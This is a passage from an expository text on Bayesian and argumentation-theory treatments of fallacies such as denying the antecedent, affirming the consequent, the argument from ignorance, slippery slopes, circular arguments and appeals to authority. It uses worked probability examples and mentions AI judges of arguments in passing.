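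A more serious difficulty is that the added premise does not make the argument any stronger, as Stone (2012) points out in *Denying the Antecedent*. Someone who thinks that retribution could justify capital punishment will reject both the DA and the added premise for the same reason. On the conditional-probability reading, the probability of the added premise, "if not p, then not q", is P(not-q | not-p), which is also the probability that the original DA gives its conclusion. So a charitable judge and a strict one can disagree about whether the form is valid, but they must agree about how strongly to believe the conclusion.

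Sometimes, though, the speaker does convey "only if". If a parent says "if you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars", the child will understand that they won't get the money if they don't mow it. Linguists call this conditional perfection. The usual explanation, based on Paul Grice's work on conversation, is that a cooperative speaker gives as much relevant information as the listener needs, so a parent who would also pay for washing the car would have mentioned it. On this basis, Moldovan (2009), in *Pragmatic Considerations in the Interpretation of Denying the Antecedent*, argues that some passages that look like DA systematically express valid arguments. In a later paper, Moldovan found several problems in the standard account of how perfection arises and discussed alternatives.

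The listener can infer from the speaker's silence only that the speaker knows of no other way to get q, or thinks none is relevant. That is enough for a promise, because the parent decides what else will earn five dollars, but not for wet ground, because the speaker doesn't control sprinklers and may never have thought about them. A judge can therefore use the "only if" reading much more safely for promises, threats and rules, where the speaker or rule-maker decides what else leads to q, than for causes and symptoms.

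### Rejecting a reason or proving the opposite

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2016), in *Denying the Antecedent*, separate two challenges to the textbook view of DA. One is that people seldom commit it, because the suspect passages usually have a valid reading. The other is that some uses of DA are legitimate as they stand. Godden and Walton (2004) make the second kind of challenge by treating DA as a move in a dialogue. A proponent has argued that q is true because p is true and p implies q, and an opponent answers that p is false. The opponent may then conclude that nobody should accept q for that reason, but it would be a fallacy to conclude that q is false. Even the limited conclusion means that the proponent must either give up q or find another reason for it.

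*Denying The Antecedent Probabilized*, by Frank Zenker, describes in terms of probability two ways a proponent can respond to hearing that p is false. The proponent can withdraw p, which returns q to the probability it had before anyone asserted p, or accept that p is false, which lowers q's probability to the background rate, P(q | not-p).

Stone uses a logic textbook example that shows how much these can differ: if Carl embezzled the college funds, he is guilty of a felony; he didn't embezzle them; so he isn't guilty of a felony. Suppose that before the dispute there was an even chance that Carl embezzled the money. The table gives the probability that he is guilty of some felony, first if someone like him has a 1% chance of having committed another felony, and then if he also faces a second charge that is 60% likely to be true.

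| | Embezzlement asserted | Assertion withdrawn | Embezzlement denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other suspicion | 1 | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| Second charge | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Withdrawing the accusation leaves Carl under suspicion in both cases. Only in the first does the denial make him probably innocent of any felony.

Zenker regards withdrawal as little more than a delaying tactic, because the opponent can ask on the next turn how likely q is if p is false (the background rate). He argues that a proponent who offered p as a reason for q can't reasonably answer with a high number, since it would then be unclear why p was worth mentioning. He concludes that the proponent is committed to a background rate of no more than 0.5, and on that assumption the opponent wins. But the second row of the table is a counterexample. Embezzlement is relevant to whether Carl is a felon, since it raises the probability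 from 0.80 to 1, yet the background rate is 0.60. Relevance requires only that the background rate be lower than P(q | p). Zenker acknowledges that his assumption, together with the 0.5 threshold, comes close to stating the opponent's conclusion.

### Two defences of the forms as stated

Stone thinks Godden and Walton concede too little. He holds that the opponent may conclude that q is probably false without an extra premise or a special kind of dialogue. He appeals to the principle of total evidence, which is that we should base a belief on everything we know that bears on it. If p was part of the evidence for q, finding out that p is false weakens the total evidence for q, so q becomes less probable.

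Stone is right that a DA supports its conclusion whenever the corresponding MP supports its own. If learning p would raise the probability of q, then learning not-p must lower it, because P(q) lies between P(q | p) and the background rate. No consistent set of probabilities lets p and not-p both raise the probability of q, although Zenker's paper and his joint paper with David Godden both allow for that case. Stone also claims that q is probably false once we learn not-p, but that doesn't follow. With the second charge, learning that Carl is not an embezzler doubles the probability that he is not a felon, from 0.20 to 0.40, but he is still probably a felon.

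Godden and Zenker give a more extreme example. In a lottery where players choose six numbers from 49, if a ticket's first number doesn't match, the ticket can't win the jackpot. If the first number does match, we would infer by DA that the ticket wins. The match raises the probability of winning about eightfold, but only from 1 in 14 million to 1 in 1.7 million. Affirming the consequent (AC) fails differently with the same conditional. Here we infer from a ticket's loss that its first number didn't match. That conclusion is 88% probable, but it was 88% probable before the draw too, so learning that the ticket lost adds practically no support for it.

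In 2009, Luciano Floridi defended AC and DA as "quick and dirty" informational shortcuts, which he described as Bayes' theorem with some of its probabilities removed. People who use them assume that there are no false positives (cases where q occurs without p), or that such cases are too rare to matter. If there are none, the background rate is zero and both inferences lead to certainty. Floridi accepted that the assumption is a logical mistake, but thought the shortcuts could still be worth using, if people manage them carefully, because they save time and information.

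How safe it is to ignore the background rate, which is how often q occurs without p, depends on the form of the argument. If the rate is 1%, denying the antecedent (DA) treats a conclusion that is 99% probable as certain, an error of only one percentage point. Affirming the consequent (AC) can be far less accurate at the same rate, because it works only when false positives are rare compared with p itself. Suppose that p produces q 90% of the time. If p has a prior probability of 5%, observing q raises it to 83%, so treating p as certain is a moderate risk. If the prior is 1 in 1,000, observing q raises it only to 8%, and concluding p is wrong more than nine times in ten.

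### The objection from what the premises omit

Godden and Zenker object to both defences. They accept that some instances of AC and DA are good arguments, but hold that the stated premises never make them good. They try to show this for each of the main theories of what "if" means.

On the material reading, "if p then q" rules out only p without q. The paper represents all the possibilities as a line, with the p cases forming a stretch inside the q cases. The conditional is true whether p fills nearly all of the q stretch, which makes affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent strong inferences, or only a sliver of it, which makes them very weak. One of the paper's examples is "if something is an orchid, then it is a plant". At an orchid show, learning that something is a plant makes it very likely to be an orchid. In a forest it doesn't, though the conditional is equally true there.

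Weakening the conditional to allow exceptions makes modus ponens and modus tollens risky, and it still leaves out how often q occurs without p.

A third theory treats the conditional as something like a conditional bet, which is off if p turns out false. Godden and Zenker conclude that the conditional then can't support DA, whose second premise calls off the bet, and that AC becomes trivial, because the conditional applies only where p is already true. This underrates AC. A doctor who doesn't yet know whether a patient has measles can still use the fact that people with measles usually have a rash. Even if the conditional has no truth value for patients without measles, it gives P(rash | measles), which the doctor needs for Bayes' theorem whether or not this patient has the disease.

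On the last theory, Robert Stalnaker's, "if it has rained, the ground is wet" is true if the ground is wet in whichever possible situation with rain is most like the actual one. On a night without rain, the conditional is about a situation that didn't happen, and it leaves open whether the ground is actually wet.

Godden and Zenker conclude that an arguer who uses AC or DA has not cited the facts on which the conclusion depends, and so has not yet given a reason for it. If the conclusion turns out to be true, the inference reached it by accident. They recommend continuing to treat both forms as fallacies.

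The objection goes too far in denying that the premises give any support. When we know that a conditional has no exceptions, learning q can't count against p and will usually count for it. But the objection is right that we can't work out the size of the effect from the premises, and if the effect is negligible, the argument is useless in practice. If the conditional has exceptions, we can't even tell whether q counts for or against p, but modus ponens has the same problem, since we can't tell whether p counts for or against q.

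Like MP, DA needs only one number to give the probability of its conclusion, which is the background rate. Zenker counts three for DA, which makes it look worse than it is, because the other two, P(p) and P(q), matter only for working out how much the argument has added. The difference between the forms is that the speaker has vouched for the number MP needs but hasn't mentioned the one DA needs.

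### Who has to supply the missing number

A Bayesian would naturally reply that every everyday argument relies on unstated premises. "Socrates is a man, so he is mortal" omits the premise that men are mortal, and nobody objects. When a reviewer raised this point, Godden and Zenker answered that it matters which premise is omitted. An arguer may leave a premise unstated if both sides accept it and it is reasonable for them to do so. Godden and Zenker think the background rate doesn't usually meet these conditions, because the argument depends crucially on it, so it should be stated.

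Whether the background rate qualifies surely depends on the audience. In the town with few sprinklers, two neighbours who see a wet lawn both know that almost nobody there waters the grass, so the rate is common knowledge between them and passes Godden and Zenker's own test. If one of them says "the lawn's wet, so it probably rained", it would be pedantic to ask for figures. In a letter to a stranger, the same sentence leaves out a rate the stranger has no way of knowing. Godden and Zenker therefore give good grounds for not accepting AC and DA by default, but not for rejecting an instance whose missing number everyone present could supply. An AI judge is often in the stranger's position, with a paragraph of text and only general knowledge of the place it describes.

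When the number is in doubt, either the arguer or the critic has to bear the burden of proof. Godden and Zenker mention a distinction that Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Douglas Walton drew in 2007 between two kinds of condition that can defeat an argument. We presume that an exception is absent, so a critic who raises one has to produce evidence for it. A critic can challenge an assumption without evidence, and the arguer must then show that it holds. Applied to AC, this suggests that the burden should depend on how strong the claim is. A person who says that it must have rained has ruled out sprinklers, hoses and burst pipes, and has to defend that as soon as anyone asks. A person who says that it probably rained has only claimed that such causes are uncommon. Answering "it could have been something else" doesn't contradict that, so the critic needs evidence, such as having seen a sprinkler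 running next door.

The burden should also be heavier when mistakes have serious consequences. Godden and Zenker point to medicine, where researchers have traced misdiagnoses to shortcuts that work well enough elsewhere.

In court, the rules assign the burden of proof in advance, so the weaker reading of DA can be all a party needs. Zenker imagines a defence lawyer who argues that the client would probably be guilty if he had been at the crime scene, but he wasn't there, so he probably isn't guilty. As a claim about probability, this depends on how likely the client is to be guilty even though he wasn't there, for instance because he hired someone. But the defence doesn't have to prove innocence. If the client's presence at the scene was the prosecution's only evidence, removing that evidence is enough. Zenker notes that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen proposed a different scale of probability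 for such settings, running from no evidence to proof. On that scale, a weak case for guilt isn't automatically a strong case for innocence.

### The fallacy fork

*The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci, 2015) uses the difficulty of interpreting arguments to argue against fallacy labels in general. It poses a dilemma called the Fallacy Fork. If we define a fallacy strictly, as an argument whose conclusion is claimed to follow with certainty, we can easily show that the argument is invalid, but hardly anyone outside a textbook argues that way. If we define it loosely enough to cover what people really say, the definition also covers many reasonable arguments.

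Their main example is *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, the inference that A caused B because B came after A. They argue that even committed homeopaths don't think a pill is proven to work just because a cold got better after it. Homeopaths also have a theory about why the pill would work, and that theory is wrong. Someone who eats wild mushrooms and feels sick a few hours later has good reason to suspect the mushrooms. The suspicion is weaker if that person is prone to airsickness and their plane has just taken off, because they would then be more likely to feel sick anyway, even though the inference has the same form.

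How common fallacies are matters to this debate because many philosophers make frequency part of the definition, so a mistake that nobody makes would not count as a fallacy. Paglieri quotes Trudy Govier, who defines a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that "occurs with some frequency in real arguments" and is characteristically deceptive.

The sceptic and blogger Steven Novella replied to Boudry (2017), *The Fallacy Fork*, which had taken the argument to a wider audience. Novella (2017), in *Are Logical Fallacies Useful?*, agrees that the fork exists but denies that real arguments sit at its two ends. He thinks most bad arguments fall in a "sweet spot" between them, where people qualify their claims enough to sound reasonable but not enough to be reasonable. An example is the patient who feels better after acupuncture and concludes that the acupuncture caused the improvement. He argues that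 fallacies can exist without a sharp line between good and bad arguments, just as some people are tall even though no sharp line separates tall people from short ones.

In *Playing Fallacy “Gotcha!”*, his January 2018 reply, Boudry complained that his critics kept insisting fallacies were everywhere but quoted hardly any. He objected to the term "fallacy" because, he said, clear examples are so hard to find, not because it is vague. He is happy to use "pseudoscience", which is also vague, because astrology and homeopathy are clear examples of it. Neither Boudry nor Novella had counted fallacies. Boudry relied on his own searches and teaching experience, and Novella on years of arguing with believers in the paranormal, so their exchange does little more than Burke's nine passages to settle how common fallacies are.

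Boudry restated the case in *The Fallacy Fallacy* (2026), this time including affirming the consequent (AC). He observes that anyone who sees a wet street will conclude that it probably rained, and that what one person calls AC another calls inference to the best explanation. He also says he stopped asking students to find fallacies in newspapers and political debates because they began to see them everywhere, applied labels instead of engaging with the arguments, and were mostly wrong.

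In *Why Fallacies Don't Exist*, a longer version of the essay, Boudry makes a concession that weakens the dilemma. He accepts that the prosecutor's fallacy deserves its name and is a serious, recurring error in the courts. The prosecutor claims only a probability, so the strict definition doesn't apply, but reversing a conditional probability is a definite mistake in any context. An inductive argument can therefore be mistaken in a way that is both common and precisely definable. That leaves room for Novella's sweet spot, at least where the arguer's claim is definite enough to compare with the right probability.

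The two camps are closer on what a critic should do than the titles suggest. Boudry and colleagues proposed in 2015 that someone who suspects a fallacy should ask which further conditions would make the argument work, and see whether the arguer can supply them. Stephen Downes, who has taught fallacies for years, responded to the 2026 essay with a three-step method in which students look for signs of a fallacy, reconstruct the reasoning to check that the fallacy is really there, and then show why the reasoning fails. He says a student who names the fallacy in the reply is "doing it wrong". In a case of affirming the consequent, both approaches lead the critic to ask what else could have wet the ground and how often it does.

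### Cases where the reading is clear

The setting sometimes decides how an argument should be read, and a judge who trusts valid forms can miss this. A host says there's beer in the fridge if you're thirsty. You are thirsty, so you conclude that there is beer in the fridge. Godden and Zenker use this example to show that the form of modus ponens doesn't guarantee a sensible inference. Your thirst has nothing to do with whether there is beer. The host was telling you about the beer outright and used "if" to say when you might want to know.

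An argument should also be read as deductive if an exam question asks whether its conclusion follows necessarily, or if the instructions are to use only the stated premises. A student who answers that wet ground makes rain likely may be right, but hasn't said whether the premises guarantee that it rained.

Mathematical proof is the clearest case, because AC is an error there whatever the background rate. Suppose a student tries to prove that −1 = 1. The student argues that if −1 = 1, then squaring both sides gives 1 = 1, which is true, and concludes that −1 = 1. The steps are correct until the student uses AC to infer −1 = 1 from 1 = 1.

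Even if AC usually gives true conclusions, that doesn't justify allowing it in proofs. Godden and Zenker show in a footnote that adding AC to the rules of standard logic makes the logic inconsistent. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so "it has rained and it has not rained" implies "it has rained or it has not rained". The second statement is always true, so by AC the contradiction is true as well.

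Mathematicians use AC, in the way Pólya described, to decide what to believe before they have a proof. But a conjecture can be false even after many of its consequences have turned out to be true. Fermat believed that every number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime. The first five are, but Euler later found that the sixth, 4,294,967,297, is divisible by 641. The five successful predictions were a fair reason to take the conjecture seriously, but they could not have served as a step in a proof.

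Some proofs that look like affirming the consequent are easy to repair. To prove that a² + b² ≥ 2ab, students often start from that inequality, subtract 2ab from both sides to get (a − b)² ≥ 0, and stop because a square can't be negative. They have assumed what they had to prove and derived something true from it. But subtracting 2ab is reversible, unlike squaring, so they can start from (a − b)² ≥ 0 and add 2ab to both sides to get the result. A grader should mark the first version as an error, even though the inequality is true and the correction takes one line.

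## Arguments from ignorance, authority, circularity and slippery slopes

A grader can judge a proof by its form alone, but most tests of AI judges use informal fallacies, where form is little help. When an informal fallacy is a bad argument, the fault is in its content, not its logical form. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, argue this for the argument from ignorance, the circular argument and the slippery slope by matching each to widely accepted arguments with the same structure. Some textbook fallacies are even valid, such as "God exists, because God exists", which cannot have a true premise and a false conclusion.

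We can therefore ask about these arguments, as with the wet ground, how much more likely the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false.

### Arguments from ignorance

An argument from ignorance treats a lack of evidence as a reason to believe something. An example is "this drug is safe, because nobody has reported any harm". How good it is depends mostly on how well people have looked, and we need three estimates to work it out:

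- P(harm), the prior probability that the drug is harmful
- sensitivity, the probability that the search finds harm if the drug is harmful
- specificity, the probability that the search finds nothing if the drug is safe

A search can find nothing because the drug is safe or because it missed the harm. By Bayes' theorem,

P(safe | no reports) = specificity × P(safe) / [specificity × P(safe) + (1 − sensitivity) × P(harm)]

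Suppose 300 of every 1,000 drugs like this one are harmful. With a specificity of 0.95, 665 of the 700 safe drugs produce no reports of harm. A search that catches harm 90% of the time misses 30 of the harmful drugs, so the probability that a drug without reports is safe is 665/695, or 0.96. A search that catches harm only 20% of the time misses 240, so the probability is 665/905, or 0.73. The probability before any search was 0.70, so the second search raises it by only about 0.03.

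We can write the argument as "if the drug were harmful, there would be reports; there are none; so it isn't harmful". This is modus tollens (MT), and the formula above is the MT formula with different letters. MT is valid, so a judge looking for an invalid form would not find one. The argument is weak after a poor search because its conditional fails 80% of the time.

The poor search would still be useful if it found a report of harm. Such a report is four times as likely from a harmful drug as from a safe one (0.20 against 0.05), so it would raise the probability of harm from 0.30 to 0.63. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give general conditions for this asymmetry. If a test does better than chance and its specificity is higher than its sensitivity, then, starting from even odds, a positive result is more convincing than a negative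 one. Many clinical and psychological tests meet these conditions.

The usual textbook example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. This treats the lack of a denial as support for a positive claim, which can work too. In an example from Hahn and colleagues, we ask the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and the organiser answers that Smith hasn't said no. If nobody has replied yet, we learn nothing, and if everyone has replied, Smith is coming. Between these extremes, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely Smith would be to have said no by now if Smith couldn't come. Suppose Smith had a 60% chance of coming, and half of the people who can't come would have said so by now. Smith's silence then raises the probability to 75%. If 90% of them would have said so, it rises to 94%.

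Philosophers call a record epistemically closed if it contains everything relevant, as a railway timetable is supposed to list every stop. The record of attempts to disprove ghosts is hardly closed. Even if ghosts don't exist, probably nobody would have proved it, so the lack of a proof is about equally likely whether or not they exist, and it barely changes the probability that they do.

Some argumentation theorists instead say the fault is that the believer in ghosts has unfairly shifted the burden of proof onto the sceptic. Hahn and colleagues reply that this labels the weakness without explaining it. If the lack of a disproof were good evidence, the believer would have met the burden, so we must know the evidence is poor before we can call the move unfair. They seem right about why the argument is weak, though rules about who must answer whom still affect how a debate goes.

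### Experiments on negative evidence

The same paper tested whether people's judgments follow these probabilities. In the first experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on four topics, such as whether privatising public transport is beneficial. In each dialogue one character gave another a reason, and participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be. The researchers varied the source of the evidence, the listener's earlier belief, and whether the evidence was positive or negative.

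| What varied | Stronger version | Mean rating | Weaker version | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | For example, a research body | 5.58 | For example, passers-by interviewed on TV | 3.21 |
| Type of evidence | Positive | 4.53 | Negative | 4.27 |
| Listener's earlier belief | "Fairly convinced" | 4.47 | "Sort of" believed it | 4.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction that Bayes' theorem predicts, but the source had a much larger effect than the other two factors. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) reported an earlier experiment that varied the amount of evidence, in which participants found fifty studies more convincing than one. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) applied the Bayesian approach to circular and slippery slope arguments. They also fitted a Bayesian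 model to the 2005 ratings. *Rational argument, rational inference* (Hahn, Harris and Oaksford, 2013) explains that such a fit shows that a pattern of responses is compatible with the theory. This is a weaker test than predicting the ratings in advance.

One of the averages is hard to reconcile with the theory. The listener already believed the claim to some extent, and the passers-by agreed with it, yet the average rating was only 3.21. If 5 means an even chance, participants thought that weak evidence for the claim should leave the listener doubting it. Perhaps they were rating the argument rather than the listener's resulting belief. Or they may have reasoned that someone with a better source would have cited it.

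Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, found that people do reason in the second way. They asked 95 students to rate whether an applicant, James, should get a place to study mathematics, and then showed them a reference. When James's mathematics teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, ratings fell. The same words made no reliable difference when they came from a tutor who saw James once a term, and they raised ratings slightly when the teacher had already praised James's mathematics. A teacher who thought James was good at mathematics would surely have said so, and inferring from the omission that he isn't is an argument from ignorance.

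In the formula that Harris and colleagues use, silence counts against a claim when silence is less likely if the claim is true than if it is false. They asked participants for these two probabilities. Of the 62 who saw only the weak reference and answered, 58 gave values for which the formula predicts a fall in ratings. Those 58 must include most of the tutor's group, yet that group's ratings did not reliably fall. So the direction of the inequality can't explain the difference between the teacher's and tutor's groups, although its size might.

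The second experiment in the 2005 paper tested the form of the ghost argument. Seventy-two undergraduates judged conclusions drawn from a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. Arguments from the lack of a denial averaged 3.36 out of 10 across the four topics, but the library argument, that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue had no record of its absence, averaged 6.16. The reverse argument, that the book was missing because the catalogue had no record of its presence, averaged only 4.00. So the ghost argument's form can be the more convincing of the two when the records are good enough.

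### Slippery slopes

A slippery slope argument is an objection to a first step on the grounds that it will lead to a bad end, usually through several further steps. *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) uses the term in a strict sense, for arguments that people will come to accept a bad end they now reject once they have allowed the first step. For example, legalising cannabis might soften attitudes to drugs in general until cocaine became legal too.

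We find the probability of the final outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Four steps that are each 80% likely give 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. People who consider the steps one at a time may find each plausible and overlook how improbable the whole chain is. Douglas Walton and some other argumentation theorists have favoured Theophrastus' rule, under which the conclusion of a chain of deductive steps is at least as strong as the weakest link. If we wrote this slope as a series of modus ponens inferences, the conclusion's strength under that rule would be at least 0.8, however many 80% steps we added.

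A slippery slope argument is about what to do, so it can succeed even when the bad end is unlikely, if that end is bad enough. Suppose a reform would bring 10 units of benefit but could lead, through four steps with a probability of 0.5 each, to an end that does 200 units of harm. That end has a probability of 0.0625, so the expected harm is 12.5 units, which is more than the benefit. If each step has a probability of 0.3 instead, the expected harm is only about 1.6 units, and the argument fails.

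The background rate matters here too. If the final outcome has a 2% chance without the reform and a 6.25% chance with it, the reform adds only 4.25 percentage points. The expected loss from that increase is 8.5 units, so the reform is worth having after all.

*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) uses pairs of examples to separate how probable an outcome is from how bad it would be. The claim that a ban on automatic weapons is the first step to a communist state is a weak argument against the ban because the chain of events is so improbable. Few people would mind if legalising cannabis led people to listen to more reggae, so that argument against legalisation is weak even if the prediction is true.

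Corner and colleagues varied both how likely and how bad the feared outcome was in slippery slope arguments about identity cards, newspaper deliveries, euthanasia and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs, which 60 psychology students rated. In the euthanasia argument, the outcome was either "medical murder" or other patients feeling that their lives were less worthwhile, and the British Medical Association had either warned that clear guidelines would be hard to write or reported that most patients were unconcerned. Ratings were highest when the outcome was both likely and very bad, and lowest when it was neither. But if people multiply an outcome's probability by its badness, a change in probability should matter more when the outcome is worse, and the researchers found no significant effect of that kind. They suspected that their experiment was too small to detect one, and say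 that later work did find it.

One reason a first step might make the end more likely is that people classify new cases by comparing them with cases they have already accepted. A stretch of countryside with 179 species of large animal looks like a reasonable candidate for legal protection if the law already protects one with 194, but less so if the nearest protected one has 218. In three later experiments, reported in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) found that slippery slope arguments are stronger when the beginning and the end are more similar, because people are then more likely to put both in the same category. A judge could therefore check whether the arguer has named a mechanism and whether a clear line, such as a numerical limit in the statute, would stop it.

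In 2001, the philosopher David Enoch made a slippery slope argument against using slippery slope arguments. He argued that people can't reliably tell good ones from bad ones, so anyone who uses the good ones will end up using the bad ones too (discussed in Corner and Hahn, 2007, *Evaluating the Meta-Slope*). The euthanasia ratings suggest that people can tell them apart at least roughly when the text spells out the relevant facts. There is less evidence about how well people do when it doesn't, and Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, could still cite only a few lines of experimental research on slippery slopes.

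### Circular arguments

If a listener assigns "God exists" a probability of 0.5, the argument "God exists, because God exists" gives them no reason to change it. The argument is valid, but validity guarantees only that the conclusion is at least as probable as the premise. The listener already knew that, because the premise and the conclusion are the same claim.

Most circular arguments in real life are less direct. In the standard example, someone argues that God exists because this is stated in the Bible and the Bible is God's word. The second premise presupposes the conclusion without stating it. Hahn and Oaksford compare this with the argument that electrons exist because there are 3 cm tracks in a cloud chamber and such tracks are signatures of electrons. The tracks could not be signatures of electrons if there were no electrons, so this interpretation presupposes the conclusion in the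 same way.

The physics argument works because anyone can observe the tracks without assuming that electrons exist, and we can then compare how likely the tracks are under each hypothesis. If the probability of seeing them is 0.8 with electrons and 0.05 without, someone who started at even odds should now give electrons a probability of 0.94. The tracks also make the interpretation more probable, but it can never be more probable than the existence of electrons, which it implies. The Bible argument has the same structure, but people might well have written such a book even if there were no God. If the probability that the book exists is 0.9 with God and 0.8 without (again only for illustration), someone who started at even odds should give God's existence a probability of 0.53.

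This kind of mutual support is legitimate only if the observation could have come out differently. A physicist who would have called any mark in the chamber an electron track learns nothing from the marks, because the likelihood ratio is 1. It would also be a mistake to raise the probability of electrons because of the tracks, grow more confident that the tracks are signatures of electrons, and then raise the probability of electrons again for that reason, since this counts the same evidence twice.

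### Appeals to authority and personal attacks

A doctor's statement that a treatment works is evidence in the same way as a track in a cloud chamber, and its strength is again a likelihood ratio. Suppose the treatment had a 30% chance of working before anyone gave an opinion.

| Source who says that it works | Says so if it works | Says so if it doesn't | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
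| Independent specialist | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Specialist whom the manufacturer pays | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Celebrity with no relevant knowledge | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Citing a celebrity is the textbook fallacious appeal to authority, but it has the same form as citing an independent specialist, which is a good argument.

An ad hominem argument attacks the person who made a claim. If we had assumed the specialist in the second row was independent, learning about the payments should lower our estimate from 0.89 to 0.40. The attack is therefore relevant, and a judge would be wrong to flag it as a fallacy. But it can't lower the probability below the initial 0.30 unless the specialist is more likely to recommend treatments that fail than treatments that work. As with Carl and the college funds, discrediting a reason for a claim returns the claim's probability to roughly what it was before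 the reason was given. The attack also matters much less if the specialist has published trial data that others can check, since the claim then no longer depends on the specialist's word.

A person's support for a claim is sometimes evidence against it. Hahn, Harris and Oaksford describe an experiment that used an extreme case. Participants read five dialogues in which one character called something bad because Hitler had favoured it, on topics including a transport policy, a ban on smoking in parks and a children's film. They rated how convinced the other character should be, and later estimated what proportion of bad policies, and of good ones, Hitler had been responsible for. Predictions calculated from these estimates using Bayes' theorem accounted for 92% of the variation between topics, without any adjustable parameters. This is a more demanding test than fitting a model afterwards,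 but the 92% comes from group averages for only five topics.

In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner object that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments do not address how reliable a source is. The objection is somewhat unfair to Walton, whose account of expert opinion consists largely of questions about reliability.

### Walton's schemes and critical questions

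Walton and his colleagues collected dozens of argumentation schemes, which are recurring patterns of everyday argument. Each scheme has critical questions that anyone using it should be able to answer. In the scheme for expert opinion, a claim is presumably true because an expert in the relevant field asserts it. We can translate each of this scheme's six critical questions into probabilities.

| Critical question | Effect of a bad answer |
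|---|---|
| Is the source a credible expert? | The likelihood ratio moves towards 1 |
| Is the source an expert in this field? | The likelihood ratio may be exactly 1 |
| Did the source say something that implies the claim? | There may be no evidence at all |
| Is the source trustworthy? | The source becomes likelier to say so when it is false |
| Do other experts agree? | Their disagreement is further evidence, with its own ratio |
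| Does the source have evidence for the claim? | The assertion may be no better than a guess |

Walton's scheme for an argument from sign covers the inference from wet ground to rain. One of its critical questions is whether something else would better account for the sign, which amounts to asking for the background rate. The scheme is close in form to affirming the consequent, but Walton treats the inference as a reasonable presumption that a good objection can defeat.

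The questions are a good guide to what a judge should look for, but they are less helpful when the answers are mixed. If an expert has accepted one small fee from a manufacturer, and nine in ten colleagues agree with the expert, the argument partly fails one question and mostly passes another. In *A normative framework for argument quality*, Hahn and Hornikx (2015) therefore propose a Bayesian foundation for the schemes, and work through arguments from sign, expert opinion and popular opinion. They hold that a complete theory needs both traditions. That seems right, because a judge needs the questions to know to check for a fee, and Bayes' theorem to combine the fee with the consensus.

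The agreement of a thousand people is very strong evidence for a claim if each of them checked it for themselves, but little better than one person's opinion if they all read the same article. A critical question can prompt the judge to find out which is the case, and calculating the probabilities shows how much that changes the strength of the evidence.

Some researchers have used critical questions to build scheme-matched arguments, acceptable arguments that share a fallacy's scheme, and have tested classifiers on them.

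### The objection that the numbers are invented

Nobody has measured the probability that a physicist would see those tracks in a world without electrons. Walton and the philosopher Robert Ennis have both objected that putting numbers on an argument's premises is often impossible or unhelpful, because it demands precision we don't have. Hahn and Oaksford answer that we can choose the precision to suit the problem, as we do with length, where the difference between 5.5 and 5.7 cm often doesn't matter. A person could use only five values, from 0.1 for "very unlikely" to 0.9 for "almost certain", or could use ranges. Godden and Zenker (2016), in *A probabilistic analysis of argument cogency*, also accept imprecise probabilities, or rough verbal ones such as "more likely than not", when the situation doesn't require anything finer.

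An invented number is still invented on a coarser scale, though. It is better to vary the numbers and see which verdicts change. Here is the drug example again, with the same specificity of 0.95 but three different starting points.

| Probability that the drug is safe | After a search that catches 90% of harm | After a search that catches 20% of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
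| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Whether the drug is at least 95% likely to be safe after the thorough search depends on the prior. It is in two rows but not in the other, so a judge who needs that much confidence has to find out more about the prior. The poor search adds very little whatever the prior. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the likelihood ratio for silence can't exceed 1.25 even if the specificity is perfect, and a ratio of 1.25 never raises a probability by more than 6 percentage points. A judge can therefore reject the argument "nobody has reported any harm" after a poor search without having any opinion about the drug's safety.

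The same test shows that a judge should ask what share of harm the search would catch. If the judge doesn't know whether it would catch 20% or 90%, the probability in the middle row could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. The judge should then rule that the argument depends on how thorough the search was, and that the arguer needs to specify this.

Hahn and Oaksford point out that two people with different priors for a claim should still agree on which of two reasons for it is stronger, unless they also disagree about the reasons themselves. An AI judge serves users with many different opinions, so it can often defend the likelihood ratio more easily than the final probability.

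Walton also objects that a claim and its denial can both be plausible. For example, a small man accuses a large man of assault and argues that he himself would hardly have attacked someone so much stronger. The large man answers that he would hardly have attacked a small man in front of witnesses. In probability theory, both sides can't be probably right, because the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1. Hahn and Oaksford reply that this is ordinary conflicting evidence, which a court eventually has to combine into one judgment. Suppose it is certain that exactly one of the men struck the other, and someone gives a probability of 0.6 that it was the large man and 0.5 that it was the small one. That person should be willing to pay $6 for a bet that returns $10 if it was the large man, and $5 for the same bet on the small man. Buying both bets would lose them $1 whoever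 did it.

Priors are hardest to defend when we know nothing. For example, an urn might contain white and coloured balls in unknown proportions, with half of the coloured balls red and half blue. If we treat white and coloured as equally likely, the chance of drawing white is 1/2, but if we treat white, red and blue as equally likely, it is 1/3. Hahn and Oaksford say that the choice need not matter, because both estimates approach the true proportion after enough draws. They acknowledge that everyday arguments seldom provide that much evidence, and people with different priors may then reasonably continue to disagree. One piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the two estimates to 0.91 and 0.83. That difference is too small to matter for most purposes, but it could matter to a jury.

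## How people judge these inferences

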